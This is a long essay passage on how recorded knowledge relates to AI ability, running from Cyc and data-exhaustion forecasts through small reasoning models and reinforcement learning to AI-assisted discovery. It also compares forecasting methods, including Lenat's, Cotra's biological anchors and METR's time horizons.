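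A list of concepts would also not be a list of facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once only about 1 per cent of the time or less in the cases they sampled. But one neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" both when the text is about the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons stand for something related to the fact. Cyc's staff can correct a mistake about the Gospel by editing one entry, whereas in Llama the same fact depends on many neurons, at least one of which also helps with the password program.

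## Whether having the recorded knowledge gives general ability, or limits it

Lenat expected general ability to follow once a machine knew what people know. A newer, almost opposite forecast is that a machine that learns from human writing will get about as good as the writing allows and then stop improving, because the amount of writing is limited. Both forecasts tie a machine's ability to how much recorded knowledge it has absorbed. Language models have now absorbed a large share of that knowledge, so researchers can check how closely it is related to ability.

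### What broad text produced

A language model trained only to predict text continues whatever text it receives. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called this "autocomplete" in a 2025 interview with Patel. He recalled being astonished when OpenAI's InstructGPT paper showed that a little more training, on text that looks like conversation, turns such a model into an assistant that keeps what it learned from the web.

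Models acquired broad knowledge along with competence in many subjects, which is a good part of what Lenat hoped for. Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued that strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge, and models seem to pick up such strategies from text in which people reason.

But the amount a model knows is a poor guide to what it can do. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters and scored roughly 44 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Goedecke points out in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that a later Google model scores about 65 per cent with only 3 billion parameters, which leave room for far fewer facts.

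Li found that newer models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, but that their reasoning improved. Among open models of the same size, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month.

### Small models that solve hard problems

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Sina Weibo, pushed the separation much further in *VibeThinker-3B*. They started from an open model with 3 billion parameters and trained it heavily on maths, programming and science problems, most with answers a program can check. Its scores are shown below beside those of three larger models.

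| Model | Parameters | Maths (AIME 2026) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 56.8 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker matches DeepSeek V3.2 in maths and coding with less than 1/200 of the parameters. Phi-4 beats VibeThinker by nearly 12 points in science but trails it by more than 20 in maths. If one general ability produced all three scores, the models would rank in roughly the same order in each subject.

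The science questions test reasoning as well as recall, so they probably understate how far the small model falls behind in recall. On Li's test, scores rise by about 16 points with a tenfold increase in size, so based on size alone, DeepSeek V3.2 would score about 38 points higher than VibeThinker.

Xu and colleagues explain the gap much as Li does, by saying that reasoning skills fit into few parameters and facts don't. They think problems with checkable answers need a few reusable skills, such as searching, keeping to constraints and correcting errors.

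A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checked for this by cutting off the ends of maths problems. One model was given only the first 60 per cent of each problem in a popular older collection and answered 20 per cent correctly, which suggests it had memorised some of them. It answered none correctly when given competition problems from 2025 cut the same way. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested VibeThinker on 32 problems from programming contests held in April and May 2026. It wrote four programs for each, and 123 of the 128 passed.

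Broad knowledge still played a part in making VibeThinker, because the model learned from worked solutions written by stronger models, which had presumably learned from the web. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a model that relied less on the quantity of text. It trained on 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), not counting repeats, and still did well on school and competition maths. By Allen-Zhu and Li's count, that is only about one and a half times the text of the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

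Recall and reasoning are not fully separate, though, since thinking helps models produce facts they have stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that thinking helps no more on questions that need several steps than on simple ones. The benefit seems to come from writing about the subject, but an error along the way can also lead the model to a wrong answer. Some of what looks like a model's knowledge is therefore skill at searching its memory.

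### A model with the memory taken out

Karpathy wants to separate knowledge from ability as far as possible. He has proposed a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability", in the words of a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. The model would detect when it needs a fact and look it up.

He told Patel that today's models remember so much that it distracts them. While writing nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot, he wrote his own routine to synchronise eight processors. Coding models kept suggesting the standard one because that is how people on the internet usually do it. He thinks people memorise badly and so have to look for patterns. He also thinks most of a large model's parameters go to storing rubbish from the web.

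Karpathy guessed that a core might need a billion parameters. At 2 bits each, that is 2 billion bits, only twice what Turing thought the imitation game would take. Patel thought the core could be much smaller, because small models had improved so quickly. Karpathy answered that the core needs some basic knowledge, because a model that has to look everything up can't reason internally.

Goedecke doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from knowledge, because people learn a way of reasoning from particular cases, and a model that lost the cases might lose the reasoning too. He also cites research at Anthropic in which large models had patterns for broad ideas such as "animal" or "pet", while a small model had only one for "dog". If good reasoning needs broad ideas, it may need a large model.

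VibeThinker is good evidence against this in competition maths and coding, where the problem states nearly everything the solver needs. It is much weaker evidence in medicine or law, where a person must realise that a fact matters before looking it up. A search tool doesn't remove the difficulty Dreyfus raised about relevance, because the model still has to decide what to search for.

### Practice without new text

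Models have also improved a great deal without reading anything new. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including any mistaken steps. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". Turing noted how little a reward can convey, but an automatic checker can mark many attempts at once, unlike the human teacher he described.

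According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one underlying model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from the training that follows text prediction. Li's data cast doubt on whether this is true of GPT-5.1. Models that share parameters tend to make the same mistakes about obscure facts. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56 per cent of the time. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the figure was under 10 per cent, as it is for unrelated models, so GPT-5.1 may have a new base model. These comparisons rest on few questions, though, and a new base for GPT-5.1 would not affect SemiAnalysis' account of the gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

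Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement training adds ability or only draws out what a model had already learned from text. One test is to give the original model more tries, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) found that a standard reinforcement-trained model beat its original when both had few tries, but the original overtook it when both had many. A model trained with a modified method still beat the original at 1,024 tries. It solved 80 per cent of one year's competition problems, against about 66 per cent for the standard method.

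*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) let a model from before reinforcement learning write its own solutions and replaced only a few of its decisions. On four years of competition problems, this recovered 85 to 100 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that early training mostly taught a small model to format its answers properly. Another 2,000 steps of training after progress seemed to have stopped raised the share of correct answers from 30 to 41 per cent, which the researchers regard as a real but modest gain in reasoning.

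So most of the ability, in small models at least, seems to come from text, and practice makes it reliable. Reliability can matter enormously in long tasks. A model that makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time will get a hundred decisions in a row right about once in 38,000 attempts. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time will do so in more than a third of attempts. The first model arguably already had the ability, but in practice it couldn't do the task.

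### Forecasts that text will run out

The best-known estimate of how much text there is comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They estimated that the stock of public human writing good enough for training is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing as they had, they expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

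In 2022 the same researchers had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that about half of good text was books, papers and similar sources. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than such collections, which multiplied the estimate by five. Training on the same text several times also proved useful, which multiplied it by another two to five, raising the total to 100 to 250 trillion. The new date came mainly from a broader definition of usable text, much as the supposed limit on Wikipedia depended on which subjects its editors would accept.

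A common rule is to train a model on 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, about nine times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers can also keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could bring the same gains as a hundredfold increase in computing power normally would, after which progress would level off. They thought progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, and expected researchers to find them.

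Sutskever was blunter at a conference in December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* quotes him saying that "we have but one internet" and comparing data to fossil fuels. In *Pre training Is Dead*, a transcript of the talk, he predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." He meant that learning from ever more text would end, which doesn't imply that AI would stop improving.

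Others think text was the wrong source to rely on. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, compares the data a language model reads with what a small child sees. In the version given in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying 10 bytes a second, for a total of about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. LeCun puts this at fifty times what the biggest language models have read. By 2026 he was giving roughly equal figures for text and vision. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports them as about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes for all the text on the internet and about the same for the child's vision.

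The comparison depends almost entirely on how one measures visual input. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as 30 tokens, which would give the child only 1.7 billion tokens. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister found people process, the child has taken in about 72 megabytes, far less than any large model has read. People born blind also acquire common sense, as Dreyfus's opponents pointed out. LeCun may still be right that text alone teaches too little about the physical world, but counting bytes doesn't establish that. He is working on models that watch video and predict an abstract description of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable details.

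The journalist Timothy Lee thought that even unlimited text wouldn't help. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in late 2023, he imagined a student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 won't take her beyond it, because they mostly repeat what she knows. For this reason, he expected AI to level off near human performance on many tasks. He added that a lot of economically valuable knowledge isn't in any public text. Some of it is in people's heads or private databases, and some doesn't exist until somebody runs the experiment, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament.

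David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They agreed that models were nearing the limit of what they could learn from human data in fields such as maths, coding and science, and proposed that machines learn from the results of their own actions instead. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker.

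### Progress after the warnings

Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out between 2026 and 2032, a period that had begun by late 2026. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* shows that the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, was still repeating that range, and nothing so far has contradicted it.

A shortage of new text has not capped AI ability in areas where a machine can practise and check its answers. Karpathy said in 2025 that the largest models had stopped growing, or had shrunk, because developers got more for their money from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. He also said that coding agents were of little use to him on unusual programs such as nanochat. A year later, the evaluation group METR found that public models could finish software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

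The forecast may do better outside maths and coding. Models can write their own training text, but Karpathy warns that such text is less varied than it looks. He says that ChatGPT knows roughly three jokes, and that ten attempts to reflect on the same chapter of a book come out nearly the same. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse. In maths and coding, a checker can at least throw out the wrong answers, but no program can check a joke or a reflection on a novel that way. Practice also can't supply obscure facts, which a model still has to get from text or look up. Neither method can reach the private knowledge Lee describes, unless the people who hold it let a model work alongside them.

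### Proofs of open problems

Lee's forecast of a plateau has clearly failed in mathematics. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions that in 2026 AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a solution that becomes infinite in a finite time for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids.

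The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x − y<sup>2</sup>, y) undoes the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y<sup>2</sup>, y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and for both of these maps it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some map of the same kind will undo the original. A counterexample has a constant non-zero determinant but sends two different inputs to the same output, so nothing can undo it. Finding one took more than eighty years, but anyone with a computer can check it by working out the determinant and the two outputs.

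No text contained the counterexample, so a model can do more than repeat what people have written. But like any theorem, it followed from the axioms, so someone who believes that knowledge is a finite list can count it among the facts the list implies. A new finding about nature would therefore be stronger evidence that a model can go beyond recorded knowledge than a proof is.

People had also posed both problems. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis thinks solving conjectures is not enough and wants AI to come up with groundbreaking ones of its own. The blogger Andy Masley makes a similar distinction between knowledge and concepts. In Masley (2025), *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, he has a model work out that renovating Washington's Union Station costs about as much as half a billion pieces of avocado toast, which probably nobody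 knew before. New knowledge of that kind is easy to produce, but he finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text hinted at them.

### New facts about nature

Most facts about the physical world don't follow from axioms, so a model has to guess and someone has to check the guesses. Uzunoglu and colleagues studied what makes such guesses succeed, starting from a 2024 result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about why models make things up.

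Suppose a training set holds 1,000 statements, and 200 of them appear exactly once. Those 200 are called monofacts, and the monofact rate is 20 per cent. By a standard statistical estimate, the next true statement from the same source has about a 20 per cent chance of being missing from the set. A model whose probabilities match the real frequencies will therefore produce unseen statements about that often. Kalai and Vempala assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, nearly all the unseen statements the model produces would be false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

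Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that science is different because, for example, chemistry makes some unseen formulas far more plausible than others. They call these plausible statements the frontier. If a fraction γ of the frontier statements a model produces are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each false statement. That is one discovery per false statement when half are true, and one for every nine when a tenth are true.

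This also gives upper and lower limits on discovery. Suppose frontier statements have a 10 to 50 per cent chance of being true, and 40 per cent of the model's unseen statements fall on the frontier. With a monofact rate of 20 per cent, and ignoring errors in calibration and sampling, between 0.8 per cent (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2) and 10 per cent (0.5 × 0.2) of the model's output would be discoveries.

The tests covered two fields. In materials science, models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and in genomics, changes to a stretch of DNA that would give it a chosen level of activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result in data from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries. This held in two model families and with different amounts of thinking, but the effect weakened when repeated training made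 the models' probabilities less accurate.

This is evidence that models can state true things about nature that were absent from their training text. Other researchers had already made the same findings, and people had chosen the properties and the form of the answers. It is still a more direct test than a proof, because the facts didn't follow from anything the models had read. The theory also implies that a model that never states anything it hasn't learned will rarely be wrong but will never discover anything, so training a model to say "I don't know" may make it less useful for research.

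### A model that stops at 1911

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind distinguishes induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (working out what follows) and abduction (inventing an explanation). He argues that AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction, which he considers the hardest kind of discovery. His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because Einstein had very little data to find patterns in.

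Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, shows the same thing. In 1887 an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how physicists kept the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the ether's effect. The data alone had not forced anyone to give up the ether when Einstein explained the result without it in 1905.

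According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis has proposed testing this ability by training a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call it general AI.

The cutoff is essential because a model trained on the later history has already seen which theory won. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) showed this with a 20-billion-parameter model from 2025. The model had to choose between rival theories, such as dark energy and a kind of grey dust as the reason distant exploding stars look too faint. It picked the right theory 87 per cent of the time when the theories kept their names, but did no better than chance when the researchers renamed everything. It scored perfectly on relativity with or without the names, because it could recognise the formula.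 Removing the names also removed information that the scientists of the time had, so the test was harder than the original choice. But the result is a good reason not to trust a model's account of why an old theory was right.

Researchers have started to build models that could take the test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM and checks whether later knowledge leaked into it. The researchers gave it and similar models descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, measured how improbable each description was to each model, and asked the models questions about the events. A right answer about an event after a model's cutoff date suggests a leak. The descriptions became more improbable around the models' cutoff dates, as they should. But a modern model chose the events, so the check leans towards well-known ones and could miss a modern footnote in an old physics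 book.

The choice of cutoff year also matters. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity, and a model with a 1913 cutoff might have been trained on it. By 1911 Einstein had predicted that gravity bends light, though his figure was half the correct one, so the training data for a model with Hassabis's cutoff would include one of the theory's main ideas.

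Passing the test would mean little if people helped too much. If a model writes a million theories and a physicist picks out general relativity, the physicist has done the hard part, because Leibniz's strings also include the right theory. In a fair test, the model would have to choose its own best theory. It could use evidence available in 1911, such as the orbit of Mercury, which turned slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicted. General relativity explains the difference.

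A model's failure would mean even less, because almost no human physicist could have found the theory in those four years, and nobody concludes that the others lacked general intelligence. Testing a model on a series of smaller discoveries with different cutoff dates would be more informative, because researchers could compare its success rate with that of the scientists of each period.

Testing a model on future experiments requires no training cutoff, and the results can't leak into its training data. The model would produce a prediction that contradicts current theory and an experiment that would confirm it, and both would be published before laboratories ran the experiment. Lee's point about Edison applies here, because the test would take as long as the laboratory work.

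## Turning the size of a knowledge store into a date for general AI

A test like Hassabis's could show that a machine has general ability, but only once somebody has built it. The simplest way to forecast when that will happen is to treat building general AI as a data-entry job and estimate when the job will be finished.

### The formula

Suppose a store needs N items, and each of w workers enters r items a year. The store will be full after

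T = N / (w × r)

years. Lenat once put the time needed to write a rule at about 80 minutes. Somebody who works 2,000 hours a year has 120,000 minutes, enough for 1,500 rules. Fifty people would enter 75,000 rules a year, so they would need about 13 years for a million rules, 133 years for ten million and 1,333 years for a hundred million. Lenat named sizes across this whole range at one time or another, so his own estimates stretch the forecast from 13 years to 13 centuries. Turing's sum for his sixty programmers has the same form.

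The formula treats w and r as independent, although Cycorp found that larger teams produced less. It also keeps r constant, whereas Lenat expected r to rise steeply once the program could read.

### Rules, assertions and concepts

Cyc has averaged at most about 15,000 assertions per person-year over its history, ten times the example's rate of 1,500 rules. At Cyc's rate, fifty people would enter a million items in 16 months instead of 13 years.

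Both speeds can be right. Cyc's average of eight minutes per assertion covers both rules, which somebody has to phrase, generalise and check for exceptions, and short facts such as "Fido is a dog". If a rule takes 80 minutes and a short fact takes two, a worker who enters twelve facts for every rule averages eight minutes per assertion. A forecaster who counts the store in rules but uses the speed for assertions would then estimate a tenth of the time needed. The mistake is easy to miss because both rules and assertions look like "items".

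Counting in concepts makes the error larger. Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 plan allowed 24 minutes per concept, or 5,000 concepts per person-year, but Cyc has gained about 750 per person-year. Cyc has 17 assertions per concept, so fifty people adding assertions at its average rate would need about 23 years to enter a million concepts. Dividing a million concepts by the rate for assertions would wrongly give 16 months.

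Even with consistent units, published estimates of what one person knows run from 100,000 items to a few tens of millions. Fifty people working at Cyc's average speed would need seven weeks to enter 100,000 items and forty years to enter 30 million.

### A date for a full store

T is the date when somebody enters the last item. The date for general AI is T + D, where D is the time between filling the store and getting general ability from it. The formula gives no value for D. Lenat and Feigenbaum put it at about a decade of learning by reading, but if the machine also lacks something that isn't an item of knowledge, D could be any length.

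They expected D to be short because adding knowledge had directly produced ability in narrow fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave figures for Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For a compound with the formula C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>43</sub>N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced these to 14.7 million. Rules for reading mass spectra, one kind of laboratory measurement, left 1.28 million, and general principles of chemistry left 1.07 million. When the builders added rules for a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, only one structure remained.

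Dendral is good evidence that knowledge can replace searching, but it doesn't support a forecast based on counting pieces of knowledge. The general principles removed only a sixth of the remaining structures, and the last set of rules removed all but one of more than a million. Someone counting Dendral's rules would not have predicted that jump. Dendral's builders also knew what a finished answer looked like, because a sample has one structure, but nobody has an equivalent for general ability.

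The forecasts below all start from a claimed size.

| Forecast | Claimed size | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10<sup>9</sup> bits for the imitation game | about 2000 | Home computers had the memory but could not play well |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987 | under a million concepts | about 1997, then a decade of reading | About 100,000 concepts in 1995 |
| Lenat, 1989 | 50 million entries | end of 1994 | About a million in 1995 |
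| Lenat, 2001 | 100 million assertions | 2007 | About 25 million in 2021 |
| Wikipedia's editors, 2010 | 4.38 million articles | growth fading through the 2010s | Passed in 2013, and still growing |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | 10 trillion tokens of good text | 2024 | Revised in 2024 to 300 trillion, for 2026 to 2032 |

The last two rows are predictions of a limit rather than of general AI, and in both the supposed total was too small. Turing's row is the most informative because engineers reached the storage size he predicted on time, but the ability he expected took another two decades.

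### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether Cyc had been worth attempting. In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson (2008) found it plausible that, as Lenat had concluded from Eurisko, programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and researchers overrate architecture, the design of the program itself. He thought no other knowledge store came near Cyc's size and integration. If knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat believed, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. He wasn't predicting quick success, since Cyc seemed to hold only a small fraction of common sense, and he saw little cause for optimism about human-level AI soon.

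Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English name inside a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well if its programmers had called the rook "G0417", because its code specifies how a rook moves. Cyc could perhaps still count. But its entry that horses have heads would become "G0417s have G0555s", and in Yudkowsky's view nothing would connect that to horses.

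Hanson objected that this was a terrible test of the knowledge people use in conversation, because the same swap would destroy a person's ability to hold one. Yudkowsky replied that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc.

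Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a blog post that judges their wider debate, points out that the most advanced AI systems don't need to import anything from Cyc. It adds that Hanson had partly conceded by 2011, when he said that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong format.

His argument from renaming went too far, though. A language model receives each piece of a word as an arbitrary number. If engineers shuffled those numbers consistently through all the training text, the model would learn just as well. A model trained only on text can therefore learn only from relations between symbols, yet such models correctly answer questions about wet horses and barns. Relations between symbols can carry knowledge of the world if there are enough of them. Cyc must have a different weakness, perhaps too few entries or an inability to read.

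According to the same post, Hanson comes out slightly ahead on the wider question of whether content or architecture matters more. He expected AI designs to converge and to share improvements, and most systems now use one design, the transformer. He also gave more weight to computing power, whereas Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. That guess looks less strange now that small models such as VibeThinker match far larger ones in contest maths, but producing such models took vastly more computing power than any desktop had.

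According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, it is hard to say who was right about the value of human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without seeing any human games, which favours Yudkowsky. GPT-4 and similar models, which are far more general, learned from a large share of everything people have written, which favours Hanson. A reader commenting on the post disagrees, arguing that Hanson's view implied deep learning could not work, because each skill would need its own engineering, and that this is why he admired Cyc.

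The comment is fair to the 2008 post. Hanson argued there that a machine needs a great deal of what people have already learned, and language models have borne that out. He also thought people had to code that knowledge explicitly, by hand, until a machine could read for itself, which was wrong. During the debate, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could buy a standard database of "cognitive content" and plug it into a new AI system. Nobody could then, but builders now download an open model and train it further, as Xu and colleagues did to make VibeThinker, so a reusable store of content exists in the form of parameters.

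Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky gave a date. Yudkowsky summed up his view as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". That was honest and probably wise, but it makes his forecast hard to score. Hanson, discussing another author's predictions, said that scoring a forecast properly requires a probability for each item and a rival forecast of the same items. On television, Lenat gave Cyc a 60 per cent chance of success, and he also published dates, so his forecasts were easier to check than those of most of his critics.

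### Computing power instead of a store

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on computation rather than on an amount of knowledge. In her draft report on "biological anchors", she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

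Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation training would require. If a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a person of about thirty, who has lived roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, has used 10<sup>24</sup> operations to learn what they know. If training has to repeat evolution as well, it needs about 10<sup>41</sup>. She weighted several amounts in this range and projected the price of computing, the efficiency of training methods and the size of budgets. She arrived at roughly even odds by 2050, and two years later moved the date to about 2040.

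The two amounts differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, which would make Lenat's formula useless. Cotra's method survives because computing power grows by multiplication. If the available amount is n, the required amount is N, and the available amount doubles every d years, the wait is

T = d × log<sub>2</sub>(N / n).

With exponential growth, the wait depends on the logarithm of N, so a tenfold error in N changes it by a fixed number of years. If the largest training run grew tenfold every two years, going from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> would take 34 years. At a constant number of items a year, as in the formula for Cyc, the higher figure would make the wait 10<sup>17</sup> times as long.

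Cotra's forecast still gives a date for an affordable training run, and it becomes a date for transformative AI only if researchers know by then how to turn the computation into ability. Lenat and Feigenbaum made a similar assumption, that a system with a full store of knowledge would be able to use it. Cotra's assumption has held up better, since models have improved steadily as developers used more computation. But reaching a given amount of computation doesn't guarantee the ability. In the early 2020s developers passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the lowest amount in her forecast, and the resulting models were not transformative in her sense. She had given that amount little weight.

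### Measured performance instead of a store

METR measures what models can do and needs no theory of what the ability is made of. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

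P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>k</sup>),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance falls. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task, 50 per cent on a two-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour task.

Results on individual tasks are less regular than the curve. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. METR also counts only tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

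*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The logarithmic formula converts these figures into dates. At that rate, a working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings, or about nine months, away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, away. At METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, the working year would take about 43 months.

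*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026, gave a median forecast of three years until general AI. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of developers' computing. METR's figures showed no sign of slowing by November 2026.

Forecasts of this kind are quick to check. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, most likely between 15 and 40. By March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this looked much too low, because the newest model had raised the horizon from about five hours to about twelve, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. But the 27 hours reported in November, on different and harder tasks, is close to her January prediction. Lenat needed most of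 a decade to find out that he had missed a target, and he could then say that the store was still approaching its transition.

The individual measurements are less certain than the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so it would move forecast dates by only about four months. A more serious problem, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

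An hour of human work, like an "item" in Cyc, is an uneven unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. It is therefore much easier for systems to progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A trend measured between 2 and 30 minutes will overstate how fast systems can keep improving on longer tasks.

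A long time horizon on checkable tasks may also not carry over to other work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

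*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their own research tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the delay has no fixed length.

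All three methods predict when a quantity will reach a certain level, and each needs a further assumption to get from that quantity to general ability. METR's method needs the weakest assumption, because it already measures a kind of ability and the only question is how far that ability extends. But no particular number of hours marks the arrival of general AI, whereas Lenat's knowledge store would, at least in theory, be full at some point. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score.

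### How the doubters did

Skeptics who rejected a particular method have made more accurate predictions than those who rejected a whole class of machines. Yudkowsky was right to expect nothing from Cyc. Dreyfus was mostly right about systems built on facts and rules, since few researchers followed Cyc's approach, but mostly wrong about learning machines. Landgrebe and Smith were wrong about machines that converse.

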